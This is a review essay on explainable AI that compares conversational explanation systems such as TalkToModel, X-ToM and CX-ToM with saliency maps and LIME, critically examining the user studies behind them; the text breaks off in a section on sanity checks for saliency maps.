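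Conversation is a fair description of how people explain things, but this is only limited support for dialogue-based explanations. Miller's phrase includes interaction without words, so a button that brings up a second heat map for "polar bear" might be interactive enough. Miller also reports that cognitive biases affect which causes people pick out, so software that copies human explanation could copy the biases too. A doctor explaining a diagnosis has at least some access to the reasons for it, whereas a chat window needs a separate method such as LIME to supply them.

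### Whether one display can suit everyone

Zhang and colleagues point out that people want explanations for different purposes, such as debugging a model, deciding whether to follow its advice, or contesting a refused loan. They add that experts are bad at judging how much laypeople know, so the explanations experts write tend not to suit laypeople.

People in similar professions can struggle with different things. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) gave five people with healthcare backgrounds the same explanations of a heart-disease model in a chat window and on a dashboard, then interviewed three of them. A physiotherapy graduate struggled with the statistical terms. A public health student who had studied statistics did not, but found a drop-down menu confusing and wanted an overview of the conversation. A radiotherapy student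 had difficulty producing graphs.

A fixed display can answer common questions in advance, such as how accurate the model is or what a plot means. But it can't list the answer to every question about every patient, so dialogue should help most when people's questions are specific and hard to foresee.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, compared a chat assistant with a fixed page of questions and answers. Forty-two people predicted hourly bicycle rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw the same plots of how each feature affected the prediction. During practice, one group could question an assistant built on a language model, and the other could read the page, which covered the same topics. The researchers then tested what people had learned, without either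 kind of help. The chat group correctly answered 50% of the questions about how the model worked, and the other group 47%. The chat group scored 34% on questions about where the model went wrong, and the other group 31%. Neither difference was significant, and the two groups predicted rentals about equally well.

Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change this, but 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The participants made only modest use of either kind of help, and they may have learned most of what they needed from the plots. Still, a well-chosen set of written answers did as well as a chat in this study, which counts against the strong claim that only dialogue can meet people's needs.

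When an explainer takes questions, the listener, rather than the designer, has to work out what to look at. A heat map shows the snow to someone who never suspected it mattered. In a chat, the same person might ask about the ears and the muzzle, get accurate answers, and never learn about the snow. An explainer that really adapted to the listener would have to offer information without being asked, or work out what the person had missed, as X-ToM tries to do by estimating what a participant has already taken in. However, people who get one explanation often want another. Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2023), in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, found that users of their dialogue system made many requests for alternative explanations.

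### What practitioners asked for

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for half an hour each about what was missing from the explanations they used at work. Fourteen were doctors and researchers who worked with models that diagnose disease, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and 12 of the 26 had also used gradient methods such as Grad-CAM. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, but nobody understood the inner workings of any other method.

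All 26 practitioners liked that attribution gave them some understanding of deep learning models, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for or against a prediction. But 25 disliked being unable to converse with the explanation, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on it, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. When the interviewers asked what would make explanations comfortable to use every day, 24 people brought up dialogue themselves. The interviewers asked the other two about it directly, and one of them also favoured it.

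Lakkaraju and colleagues then listed what the practitioners wanted from a dialogue system:

| Requirement | Number who agreed (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Users don't have to learn or write commands | 24 |
| The system states how accurate its explanations are | 24 |
| It remembers the context and takes follow-up questions | 23 |
| It answers in real time | 21 |
| It chooses which explanation method to run | 17 |

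They used the interviews to draw up five principles for designers. The system should match each request to a suitable explanation, respond informatively, attach a reliable level of confidence, save users work, and take earlier turns into account.

The interviews are good evidence that these practitioners found static explanations frustrating, but much weaker evidence that dialogue would help, because people were comparing explanations whose faults they knew with a conversation they could mostly only imagine. One said they couldn't wait for the day it arrived. Some of what they wanted also doesn't need a conversation. A static display could state how accurate an explanation is, and Ribeiro and colleagues had already suggested showing users how well LIME's linear model fits. Lakkaraju and colleagues also warn that a dialogue would inherit the faults of the methods behind it. LIME and SHAP explanations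 can change when the input changes slightly, or when someone runs the method again.

### How TalkToModel answers a question

Three of the same researchers went on to build a dialogue system. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe a chat tool for models that classify rows of a table, such as patient records. It doesn't handle photographs. In their sample conversation about a diabetes model, the user asks what the model predicts for patients older than 30, and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) went up by 10. TalkToModel answers in three steps:

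1. A language model translates the question into a formal command. In plain words, the command is to keep the patients older than 30 and predict, then add 10 to their BMI and predict again.
2. The software runs this command on the data and the diabetes model.
3. It inserts the results into a ready-made template. The reply states that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients, and for 69.9% with the higher BMI.

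The user then asks how important BMI is for "the over thirty group". The software identifies these patients with a command that retrieves the last filter. BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among the eight features. When the user asks a further question, the software lists the two features that usually matter more, glucose and a family history score. Finally, the user asks which patients the model gets wrong. The software replies with a few rules, one of which covers 53 patients, and the model is wrong about 62.3% of them. This kind of answer is directly relevant to justified trust because people can use it to see where the model is likely to fail.

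The language model only translates questions into commands. To train it, the software fills in question templates with the feature names and values of a particular data set, which yields 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands. While the language model writes a command, the software blocks any word that would break the grammar, so the command is always valid, though it can still be the wrong one. On test questions that online workers had reworded, the best version produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of questions about diabetes, 66.4% about reoffending and 63.5% about credit. When the command had a structure that was missing from the training examples, accuracy fell to between 24.1% and 51.2%. The answer templates repeat the filter ("age greater than 30"), so an attentive user may notice a misreading.

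When someone asks why the model made a prediction, the answer usually comes from LIME or SHAP. TalkToModel runs LIME with four different settings and SHAP with one, then keeps the explanation that does best on a test of faithfulness. The test adds small random changes to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

Fudge(S) = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise on the features in S)|

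Faithfulness = Fudge(top 1) + Fudge(top 2) + … + Fudge(top K)

Here f(x) is the model's original prediction, "top 2" means the two highest-ranked features together, and K is half the number of features. Suppose one explanation ranks glucose first and BMI second, and another ranks age first and glucose second. If disturbing glucose moves the prediction by 0.10 on average, and disturbing glucose and BMI together moves it by 0.14, the first explanation scores 0.24. If disturbing age moves it by 0.02, and disturbing age and glucose together moves it by 0.11, the second scores 0.13, so the software shows the first.

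This picks the best of five candidates, but even the best may be poor. The random changes are also small, so a feature whose effect has levelled off will look unimportant, just as it does with a plain gradient. The replies in the sample conversation don't include the faithfulness score, even though 24 of the 26 practitioners wanted to know how accurate explanations were.

TalkToModel shows that dialogue and attribution can be used together. LIME and SHAP produce explanations, and dialogue is one way to deliver them. A person can read a LIME chart on a static page or ask for the same numbers in a chat.

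### TalkToModel against a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard that offers similar analyses through tabs and menus. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning beyond reading about it online, and 13 machine-learning practitioners with at least graduate-level training. The model was a set of boosted decision trees that predicted diabetes. After a tutorial on each tool, participants answered five multiple-choice questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with the dashboard, in random order. The questions included whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction, and how many people the model had wrongly predicted not to have diabetes. Participants could also answer "Could not determine".

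| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, TalkToModel | Practitioners, dashboard | Practitioners, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. Both groups were also significantly faster with TalkToModel. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

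Most people in both groups preferred the chat. Among health workers, 82.2% found it easier to use, 77.7% felt more confident in their answers with it, and 73.3% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Among the practitioners, the figures were 84.6%, 69.2% and 53.8%. The practitioners made no mistakes on the questions they answered with TalkToModel, yet only about half said they would be more likely to use it in future. One wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data themselves. Preference was a poor guide to performance here and understated the benefit of the chat.

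Part of the gap came from the dashboard's layout. Two questions about the most important features for a single prediction accounted for 47.4% of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard and 44.4% of the practitioners'. To answer them, people had to find the right tab, switch to the explanation for the right patient and rank the features. But even if everyone had answered both questions correctly, the health workers would have scored about 82% on the questions they answered with the dashboard and the practitioners about 79%, still well below their scores with TalkToModel.

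Barbu and colleagues saw the same confusion with the same dashboard software in 2026. When they used the dashboard, all five participants misidentified the feature that had contributed most to one patient's prediction, giving instead the one that mattered most to the model overall. Four of the five answered the matching question correctly in the chat. Participants rated the chat easier and clearer, typically by two points out of five, but they typically trusted the two tools equally and were equally likely to use either again. All three interviewees wanted a combination of the two. These results are suggestive at best, because only five participants remained after the researchers excluded another five for suspected cheating. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) reports an even smaller test, in which all three energy experts preferred a chat to a dashboard. Task accuracy was 100% with the chat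 and 93% with the dashboard.

Practitioners in Lakkaraju and colleagues' study wanted to treat a model as "another colleague", but in these systems the program that answers questions is different from the one that made the decision. Asked to describe the model that predicted heart disease, one participant in Barbu and colleagues' study named Gemini, the language model that ran the chat, instead of the small decision tree that made the prediction.

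How well a chat works also depends heavily on how well it follows the conversation. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's parser and templates with a single language model that could call the same explanation methods. Thirty laypeople used both versions to answer questions about the diabetes data, some of which needed several turns. They got 59.0% right with the original and 92.1% with the new version. That gap is about as large as the one Slack and colleagues found between a chat and a dashboard, although the participants and questions differed. The original sometimes failed to identify what a word like "it" referred to. Slack and colleagues reported only six failures in over 1,000 messages, so their questions probably required the system to remember less of the conversation.

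Slack and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues, tested whether people could find information while using the tool. That is useful in a busy clinic, but someone who can look up the most important feature for patient 49 may still be unable to predict what the model will do with patient 50. Neither study measured whether people noticed wrong predictions or relied on the model appropriately. Kruschel and colleagues tested what people had learned after they no longer had access to the chat, and found no advantage over written answers, but they did not compare the chat with a dashboard.

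### What other dialogue systems do

Mindlin and colleagues searched for dialogue-based systems in February 2023 and found 1,339 records, of which only 15 met their criteria. TalkToModel was not among them. The 15 systems explained robots' decisions, hotel recommendations and treatment plans, among other things, and most worked on toy problems. Twelve could answer "why" questions, but only four could answer questions about why the model had not given a different answer, the kind Miller considers most natural.

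These systems took questions but adapted little. Most filled in text templates, and none wrote free text. A few distinguished between types of user, such as experts and novices, but hardly any adjusted to the individual. None could detect a false assumption in a question. If someone asked which part of the husky's muzzle had led the classifier to label the dog a wolf, the system could not reply that the muzzle wasn't the reason. None checked whether the user had understood, and the conversation usually ended when the user stopped asking questions.

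There was also little evidence from users. Mindlin and colleagues describe evaluations of six of the systems, mostly based on ratings or on what people chose to ask. The results were generally favourable. In the hotel study, for example, people reported more trust. They count only one study that measured performance, in which Sklar and Azhar had people play a treasure-hunt game with a robot that could explain its decisions. The explanations did not significantly improve performance, and fewer than a third of the players felt the need to ask for one. This count seems to leave out the work of Akula and colleagues, who tested how well people could predict a model's behaviour and whose image-explaining system is among the 15.

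Language models have since made free-form replies easy to produce, and experiments on people have become more common. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* reviews 48 user studies of all kinds of interactive explanations and still describes the evidence for their benefits as unclear.

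## Experiments that set dialogue against saliency maps and LIME

Two studies from one research group, based mainly at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared dialogue directly with saliency maps, and the second also included LIME. Dialogue did much better in both studies, but the people who got it also got a different kind of explanation, so separating the effects of the two takes some work.

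### The blurred-image game

Akula and colleagues built X-ToM to explain a program that finds body parts in photographs and works out a person's pose and activity. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else perceives and believes.) The program records its findings in a parse graph, where each node is an object or body part and each link is a spatial relationship. It can find a body part in three ways:

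- The α process detects the part directly from the image.
- The β process infers the part from smaller parts, such as an upper body from the arms and torso. This helps when something hides part of the person.
- The γ process infers the part from a larger one, such as a right leg from the outline of the lower body.

Participants put questions to the X-ToM program, such as where the left arm is, to work out whether a blurred figure is walking or running. The program answers each question by sharpening a circular patch of the picture, called a "bubble", which may show the arm itself or the surrounding evidence from which the program inferred it.

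X-ToM chooses bubbles based on what the participant has already seen. For one photograph of a person walking, the three most influential regions were all on the right arm, so three bubbles chosen by influence alone would have shown little else. X-ToM chose the left arm, the right arm and the lower body. This is a sensible argument for tracking what the user has seen, although a full heat map would also show the rest of the body, more faintly.

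### The three minds

Akula and colleagues describe the game in terms of three "minds", each of which is a parse graph:

- M is what the program has detected in the photograph.
- U-in-M is the software's estimate of what the user has understood so far.
- M-in-U is the user's picture of what the program detects. The researchers work it out from the user's answers to test questions after the game.

U-in-M starts empty. After each question, the software updates it with Bayes' rule:

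P(U-in-M | question, history, task) ∝ P(question | history, U-in-M, task) × P(history | U-in-M, task) × P(U-in-M, task)

The history is the series of bubbles shown so far. The software estimates the first two probabilities on the right from how often each question and history came up in earlier games, and it assumes beforehand that all graphs are equally likely. Roughly speaking, if someone asks where the left arm is, they probably haven't seen it yet.

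### Choosing the next bubble

For each bubble, X-ToM chooses a body part, one of the three processes, a size and sharpness, and a relation to the earlier bubbles, such as adding detail or moving on to a new part. It measures how much a bubble reveals as

content = 1 + ½ log(4π²σ₁²σ₂²)

where σ₁ sets the size and σ₂ the sharpness. Bigger isn't always better. A large bubble over the left wrist also uncovers the elbow, and the user can't tell whether the program located the wrist exactly.

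A small neural network learns the choice by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries bubbles and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. After i bubbles, the reward is

r = (1/i) × exp(success × confidence × satisfaction / C)

Success is 1 if the user solves the task and −1 if not. Users rate their confidence and satisfaction from 1 to 5. C is the penalty for the bubbles so far, and each bubble adds 1/content to it. A confident correct answer after a few bubbles scores highest. A wrong answer makes the exponent negative, so a confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one.

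The cost term, C, seems to be inverted. Akula and colleagues say a large C means the bubbles revealed a lot, but content is in the denominator, so C is about 0.34 for the smallest, blurriest bubble and about 0.14 for the largest, sharpest one. More importantly, the reward doesn't depend on whether users can predict what the program will detect. X-ToM learned to help people solve the puzzle and feel good about it, and any gain in their understanding of the program was a by-product.

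About 2,400 online workers played the training games, which used 1,000 sports photographs. In 500 further games, 48.7% of the bubbles revealed a part that X-ToM had not yet shown, and 26% added detail to an earlier bubble. Of all the bubbles in these games, 55.3% used the α process, and the rest relied on context from smaller or larger parts.

### Without the user model

To test whether the estimate of the user's mind (U-in-M) helped, Akula and colleagues trained a second version without it. They also asked three graduate students to pick the best bubbles for 100 games and used the ones all three agreed on.

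| Who chose the bubbles | Games | Tasks solved | Bubbles per game | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ToM | 500 | 81.3% | 10.5 | 0.91 |
| X-ToM without the user model | 500 | 77.1% | 28 | 0.42 |
| Graduate students | 100 | 78.9% | 6 | 0.62 |

The user model greatly reduced the number of bubbles used. It may not have helped people solve more tasks, since a gap of 4.2 points over 500 games each could be chance, and Akula and colleagues call the success rates similar. The students' bubbles did about as well with only six per game, so X-ToM's dialogues were longer than they needed to be.

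Only this test isolates X-ToM's user model, and it measured how well people recognised a blurred picture. Someone can recognise that the person in a picture is running without learning anything about when the program will fail to detect an arm.

### The 120-person study

Akula and colleagues tested that kind of learning in a separate study. They randomly assigned 120 people from a university psychology participant pool, none with a background in computer vision, to three groups. One group used X-ToM, another saw only the program's answers, and the third saw the answers with saliency maps. Everyone then looked at new, unblurred photographs and answered multiple-choice questions about what the program would detect.

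The trust formula compares the participant's picture of the program (M-in-U) with the program's actual output (M). For one photograph and one of the three processes:

justified positive trust = (parts the program finds and the participant expected it to find) / (parts the program finds)

justified negative trust = (parts the program misses and the participant expected it to miss) / (parts the program misses)

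Suppose the program finds eight body parts and misses two. A participant correctly predicts six of the finds and both misses, but wrongly expects the program to miss the other two parts. Justified positive trust is 6/8, or 75%, and justified negative trust is 2/2, or 100%. The full formula adds up the results for α, β and γ and averages over games. The score that Akula and colleagues call "reliance" applies the same comparison to the whole graph and does not measure whether people follow advice.

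The X-ToM group scored significantly higher than the other two groups on all three measures (p < 0.01). The group with saliency maps did no better than the group that saw only answers. Akula and colleagues suggest that maps show where the evidence is but not how the program reasons from it.

Participants also rated the explanations from 0 to 9. The X-ToM group rated them higher for usefulness, sufficiency and level of detail. Ratings of confidence, understandability, accuracy and consistency did not differ significantly between the groups, nor did response times. So X-ToM users predicted the program better but did not report understanding it better. People who saw saliency maps reported relying on the program less than people who saw only its answers, although both groups predicted it about equally well.

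The test favoured X-ToM. Some questions asked about the α, β and γ processes, such as which small part of the image contributed most to inferring the larger part around it. The X-ToM group had been watching bubbles that illustrated this kind of inference. A saliency map can't show that the program found the arm first and the upper body afterwards, so the third group had to answer questions about a process they hadn't been shown. Other questions were fairer, such as in which of four photographs the program would correctly find the left arm, but the published scores combine all the questions.

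The study also had no group that saw the same bubbles in a fixed order, and none that could ask for saliency maps one at a time. It supports the claim that X-ToM taught people more about this program than saliency maps did, but it can't separate the effect of asking questions from the effects of seeing the α, β and γ evidence or of having a puzzle to solve.

Learning was slow even with the dialogue. In a follow-up, eight people went through several sessions. Their predictions about the α process improved significantly only after 2.5 sessions, and those about β and γ only after 4.5.

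### Fault-lines

The blurred-image game mostly answered questions about what was in the picture and where. Another paper from the group, *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models* (2019), sorts the questions users ask an explainer. Many are contrastive questions of the form "Why X rather than Y?" or "What if it were X rather than Y?" The group's next system answers such questions about an ordinary image classifier.

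*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains the classifier's choice with a counterfactual made of concepts instead of pixels. This explanation, called a fault-line, is the smallest set of recognisable features that would have to appear or disappear for the classifier to choose a particular other class. For example, the classifier would change its answer from toad to frog if the bumps were removed, from dog to thylacine (an extinct striped marsupial) if stripes were added, and from goat to sheep if wool were added and the horns and beard removed.

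CX-ToM has to find the concepts before it can use them, and it does this in three steps:

1. For each training image, it uses Grad-CAM to find the regions that mattered most for each class.
2. It groups similar regions from different images into clusters. Each cluster is a concept, such as "striped" or "woolly", which a set of example patches represents.
3. It measures how much each concept matters for each class, with a method called TCAV.

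TCAV trains a simple linear classifier to separate the network's internal activity for examples of the concept from its activity for random examples. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, v, is then the direction in which activity becomes more "striped". The sensitivity of class c to the concept is

S = ∇g(f(I)) · v

where f(I) is the network's internal activity for image I, and g turns this activity into a score for the class. If S for "zebra" is positive, making the activity a little more striped raises the zebra score.

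CX-ToM therefore uses the output of Grad-CAM, one of the methods it competes with. Extracting the concepts and preparing these measurements took about 37 hours on one graphics card. After that, each fault-line took about 40 seconds, which is a long pause in a conversation.

### Goat or sheep

To find the fault-line, CX-ToM minimises

α × max(g_pred − g_alt, −τ) + β × (concepts removed) + λ × (concepts added)

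g_pred is the score of the class that the network predicted, and g_alt is the score of the alternative, both after the changes. (α and β are weights here, unrelated to the processes in X-ToM.) The first term falls as g_alt rises relative to g_pred, until g_alt exceeds g_pred by τ. The other two terms penalize every concept that CX-ToM removes or adds, which keeps the explanation short.

In an invented example, the network gives a photograph 7 points for "goat" and 3 for "sheep". Adding wool raises the sheep score by 2, removing the horns lowers the goat score by 1.5, and removing the beard lowers it by 1. Set α to 2, the other two weights to 1, and τ to 0.5:

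| Change | Goat | Sheep | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 3 | 2 × 4 + 0 = 8 |
| add wool | 7 | 5 | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 |
| add wool, remove horns | 5.5 | 5 | 2 × 0.5 + 2 = 3 |
| add wool, remove horns and beard | 4.5 | 5 | 2 × (−0.5) + 3 = 2 |

The last row of the table is the lowest of all possible combinations and the first to give the answer "sheep". CX-ToM would explain that the network answered "goat" rather than "sheep" mainly because the animal has horns, a beard and no wool.

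CX-ToM makes these changes to the activity in the network's last detector layer rather than to the photograph, so nobody sees an image of a goat with wool and no horns, or checks that the network would call it a sheep. The published formula for the altered activity can't be exactly what the software computes, because it multiplies the activity by one sum over the removed concepts and another over the added ones. If an explanation only adds stripes, the first sum is zero, which makes all of the altered activity zero.

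### How CX-ToM chooses a fault-line

A user couldn't look at a fault-line for every pair among thousands of classes, so CX-ToM learns which alternative class to offer. Suppose the network labels a photograph "woman" and the other possible labels are "man" and "deer". A user who knows that the network recognises people, but doubts that it can tell women from men, should see the fault-line between "woman" and "man". A user who isn't sure that it recognises people should see the one between "woman" and "deer".

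The dialogue consists of menu choices. The user picks a photograph, then picks an alternative class from a drop-down list that the learned policy fills. CX-ToM then shows the fault-line and a question about which features mattered. The policy receives a positive reward for a correct answer, a negative reward for a wrong one, and a higher reward for shorter dialogues.

CX-ToM's policy learned from only 15 people. It also records much less about the dialogue than X-ToM, which estimated which parts of the picture the user had understood. CX-ToM's policy records whether the user has already selected a class, and learns which alternatives people generally find helpful for each prediction.

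Fault-lines don't depend on any of this. *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) introduced them a year earlier as a way to explain a classifier's decisions, and reported that they beat the existing methods. Akula's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Gaining Justified Human Trust by Improving Explainability in Vision and Language Reasoning Models*, also presents X-ToM and fault-lines as separate contributions.

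### What the CX-ToM study found

The main study used VGG-16, a standard image network, with 80 classes of everyday photographs and 57 concepts. Participants first saw 25 images with the network's answers and, in all groups but one, an explanation of each answer. They then saw eight new images without answers or explanations and had to say what the network would call them. Each group had 12 non-experts from the psychology pool or five experts who had trained image classifiers themselves. The scores below are what Akula and colleagues call justified trust:

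| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| CAM | 24.0% | 37.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LRP | 31.1% | 51.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| SHAP | 40.9% | not tested |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| CVE | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| CEM | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Fault-lines alone | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines chosen by the policy | 72.1% | 74.5% |

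CAM is the predecessor of Grad-CAM, and LRP traces the prediction back through the network layer by layer to the pixels. TCAV, used here as an explanation in its own right, shows how much a concept such as stripes matters for a class. CVE and CEM are contrastive but work on pixels. CVE finds regions that would change the answer if they were replaced with regions from an image of another class, and CEM identifies what must be present and what must be absent. Another 12 people tested SHAP in a later addition to the study.

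Akula and colleagues conclude that explanations work better as a dialogue, but most of the gain they measured came from fault-lines alone. Among non-experts, fault-lines raised the score by 47.7 points over no explanation and the policy added another 3.0, so fault-lines produced 94% of the gain. Among experts, they produced 91%.

The policy's share of the advantage could be due to chance. Twelve people judging eight images each give 96 answers, so a 3-point difference is about three answers. But the policy also did better in small repeats with two other networks, ResNet-50 and PACNet. Across all six comparisons, with experts and non-experts on three networks, its lead was between 1.0 and 4.1 points. A small real benefit is plausible, but most of the advantage comes from the fault-lines.

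The usefulness ratings are consistent with this. Non-experts rated fault-lines 6.6 out of 9 without the policy and 6.5 with it, compared with 4.2 for LIME and 3.2 for Grad-CAM.

Fault-lines combine concepts with a contrast between two classes. Each seems to help non-experts only a little on its own, as concepts alone (TCAV) and contrasts alone (CVE and CEM) scored only about 4 to 5 points above LIME in the table. Experts gained more from contrasts, but this is uncertain with five people in a group. Either combining concepts and contrasts helps much more than using them separately, or something else about the fault-lines helped.

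One possible explanation is that Akula and colleagues removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand, because they couldn't find an automatic way to do it, and they don't mention doing the same for the competing explanations. If they didn't, uncleaned LIME explanations were compared with fault-lines that a person had already checked. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrugge, 2025) has since used an image-segmentation model to identify concepts, aiming to make them easier for people to understand. These concepts might need less cleaning by hand, but the study did not test them in fault-lines.

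To separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of the explanation's content, a study would need at least four groups, one for each combination of explanation (saliency maps or fault-lines) and format (fixed display or dialogue). Neither X-ToM nor CX-ToM had a group that explored saliency maps or LIME through dialogue.

### LIME and SmoothGrad did better than the text suggests

In CX-ToM's experiment, LIME more than doubled the non-experts' score, from 21.4% to 46.1%, and SHAP came close to that. CX-ToM concludes that heat maps in general don't help, but LIME and SHAP are both attribution methods, so the scores don't support a general claim that attribution fails to improve people's predictions. They suggest that attribution methods vary a lot, with CAM hardly better than no explanation and LIME close to the methods based on concepts or contrasts.

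Akula and colleagues also state that CAM, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad did not differ significantly from no explanation. For SmoothGrad, this seems inconsistent with their own numbers. Non-experts scored 37.6% with SmoothGrad (standard deviation 2.9 points) and 21.4% without an explanation (standard deviation 2.7 points). The 16.2-point gap is more than five times either standard deviation, so with 12 people per group it would be highly significant on any usual test. It would still be significant if the reported standard deviations were really standard errors of the mean. Either the reported standard deviations are too small or the claim about significance is wrong.

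The published standard deviations look too small. If people gave one right or wrong answer for each of eight images, each person's score would be a multiple of 12.5%. A group averaging 72.1% would then have a standard deviation of at least 5 points, but the published figure is 1.1. The expert averages don't fit this scoring either. Five experts judging eight images give 40 answers, so each average should be a multiple of 2.5%, but none of the eleven is. Either Akula and colleagues scored the answers in a way they don't describe, or the table contains errors.

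Their citation for the claim about heat maps is also weaker than it looks. They describe their finding as consistent with Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper, *Attention is not Explanation*. That paper studied attention weights, which text models use while processing a sentence, and found that they often disagree with gradient-based measures of importance. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are gradient-based, so evidence against attention weights isn't evidence against these two methods.

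### What participants were predicting

CX-ToM defines justified trust as the sum of justified positive trust and justified negative trust. By that definition, someone who always trusts the network scores 100% and someone who flips a coin averages 100%, so a score of 21.4% would be far worse than guessing.

Akula and colleagues describe a different task, in which participants had to name the label that the network would give. The published score for random guessing was 6.6%, which is about what guessing among 15 labels would produce. The scores therefore seem to measure how well people predicted labels, which is a reasonable test of understanding but doesn't show whether they knew when the network would be wrong.

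Participants had to predict the network's labels, so the result may also reflect what they learned about animals rather than about the network. If the network labels most photographs correctly, a person who can recognise the animal will usually predict the label. According to one published fault-line, the network would call a deerhound a greyhound if the dog were less woolly and had a black and white pattern. A participant who knows little about dogs can learn from this what a deerhound looks like and use that on the test images without learning anything about the network, whereas a heat map over a dog's back teaches much less about breeds.

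A control group could settle this by reading the same facts about the classes as a page from a field guide, with no mention of the network. If that group predicted labels as well as the fault-line group, most of the gain would come from knowledge of animals. It would also help to test people on images the network gets wrong, because the field guide would lead them to mispredict the network's label.

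CX-ToM separately tested whether people could tell a good network from a worse one. Four people in each group saw explanations from ResNet-50 and the older, less accurate AlexNet for images that both had labelled correctly. The CX-ToM group picked ResNet-50 with an average confidence of 7.7 out of 9. The Grad-CAM, CEM and TCAV groups also picked it, with confidences of 2.6, 4.2 and 4.9 respectively, and the remaining groups failed the test. Four people per group are too few to rank the methods.

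### Have others found the same?

No other laboratory seems to have repeated either experiment. *Explainable AI as Collaborative Task Solving*, by Akula, Liu and colleagues, is a shorter report of the same 120-person study of X-ToM, so it adds no new evidence. The repeats of CX-ToM on ResNet-50 and PACNet had four non-experts or two experts per group. They had no group without explanations, so they can't show whether LIME or Grad-CAM helped on those networks.

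The closest thing to a replication comes from the same group. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) divided 180 people from the psychology pool into nine groups. They used the same type of network as the main CX-ToM study, this time to identify birds. Five groups saw explanations from CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP or SmoothGrad, three saw TCAV, CEM or CVE, and one saw no explanation. The study repeats many of the earlier comparisons, but it included neither dialogue nor fault-lines, so it can't confirm the main claim of either earlier paper.

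None of the five attribution methods did significantly better than no explanation, whereas TCAV and CVE did significantly better than the attribution methods. This matches the X-ToM result for saliency maps but conflicts with CX-ToM, where LIME more than doubled the non-experts' score. LIME may be less helpful for birds, because the patches that distinguish two species can be tiny. The new study also had larger groups, with about 20 people each instead of 12.

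The ratings changed even more. Both studies asked people with no background in the field to rate usefulness from 0 to 9:

| Explanation | CX-ToM | Akula and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| LIME | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| CEM | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| CVE | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| TCAV | 3.2 | 7.4 |

In CX-ToM, people found LIME more useful than TCAV, CEM or CVE. In the later study, participants rated all three much higher than LIME. Different images could explain part of this reversal, but it is so large that drawing conclusions from either set of ratings is risky.

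The two studies also had conflicting results on which explanations help people recognise the better network. Akula and Zhu found that CVE helped most and that Grad-CAM helped no more than giving no explanation. In CX-ToM, the Grad-CAM group had picked the better network and the CVE group had failed to. Akula and Zhu used three networks instead of two, and a comparison with four people per group could easily reverse if repeated.

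Other groups have studied the concepts and counterfactuals that make up fault-lines, but without testing the dialogue. *Meaningfully debugging model mistakes using conceptual counterfactual explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) combines the two to explain why a classifier made a particular mistake. Explaining mistakes is closer to justified negative trust than anything in the CX-ToM label test.

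Ramaswamy (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* that the choice of images used to define the concepts changed the explanations a great deal, and that many concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. In tests with people, explanations became much less useful once they drew on more than 32 concepts. CX-ToM used 57, but any one fault-line mentions only a few, so users may never have seen the whole list. CX-ToM also took its concepts from the network's own training images, which makes the choice of images less arbitrary. The manual cleaning is still somewhat arbitrary, because another team might keep different concepts and show people different fault-lines for the same image.

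## Do saliency maps and LIME show what the network computes?

The studies by Akula and colleagues measured what people learned from explanations, but didn't check whether the explanations were faithful to the network. People can learn about a network from a heat map only if the map depends on what the network has learned, and the map's appearance is poor evidence that it does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector. This simple program traces outlines wherever a photograph's brightness changes sharply, and it uses no neural network or training data.

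### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a saliency map of a trained network should change if they undid the training. In their first test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer that produces the answer and working back towards the input. This took 17 steps for the Inception image network. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. None of the training remains after the last step, so a map that still outlines the bird in an image can't be showing something the network learned.

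In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't reflect the relation between images and labels.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | passes |
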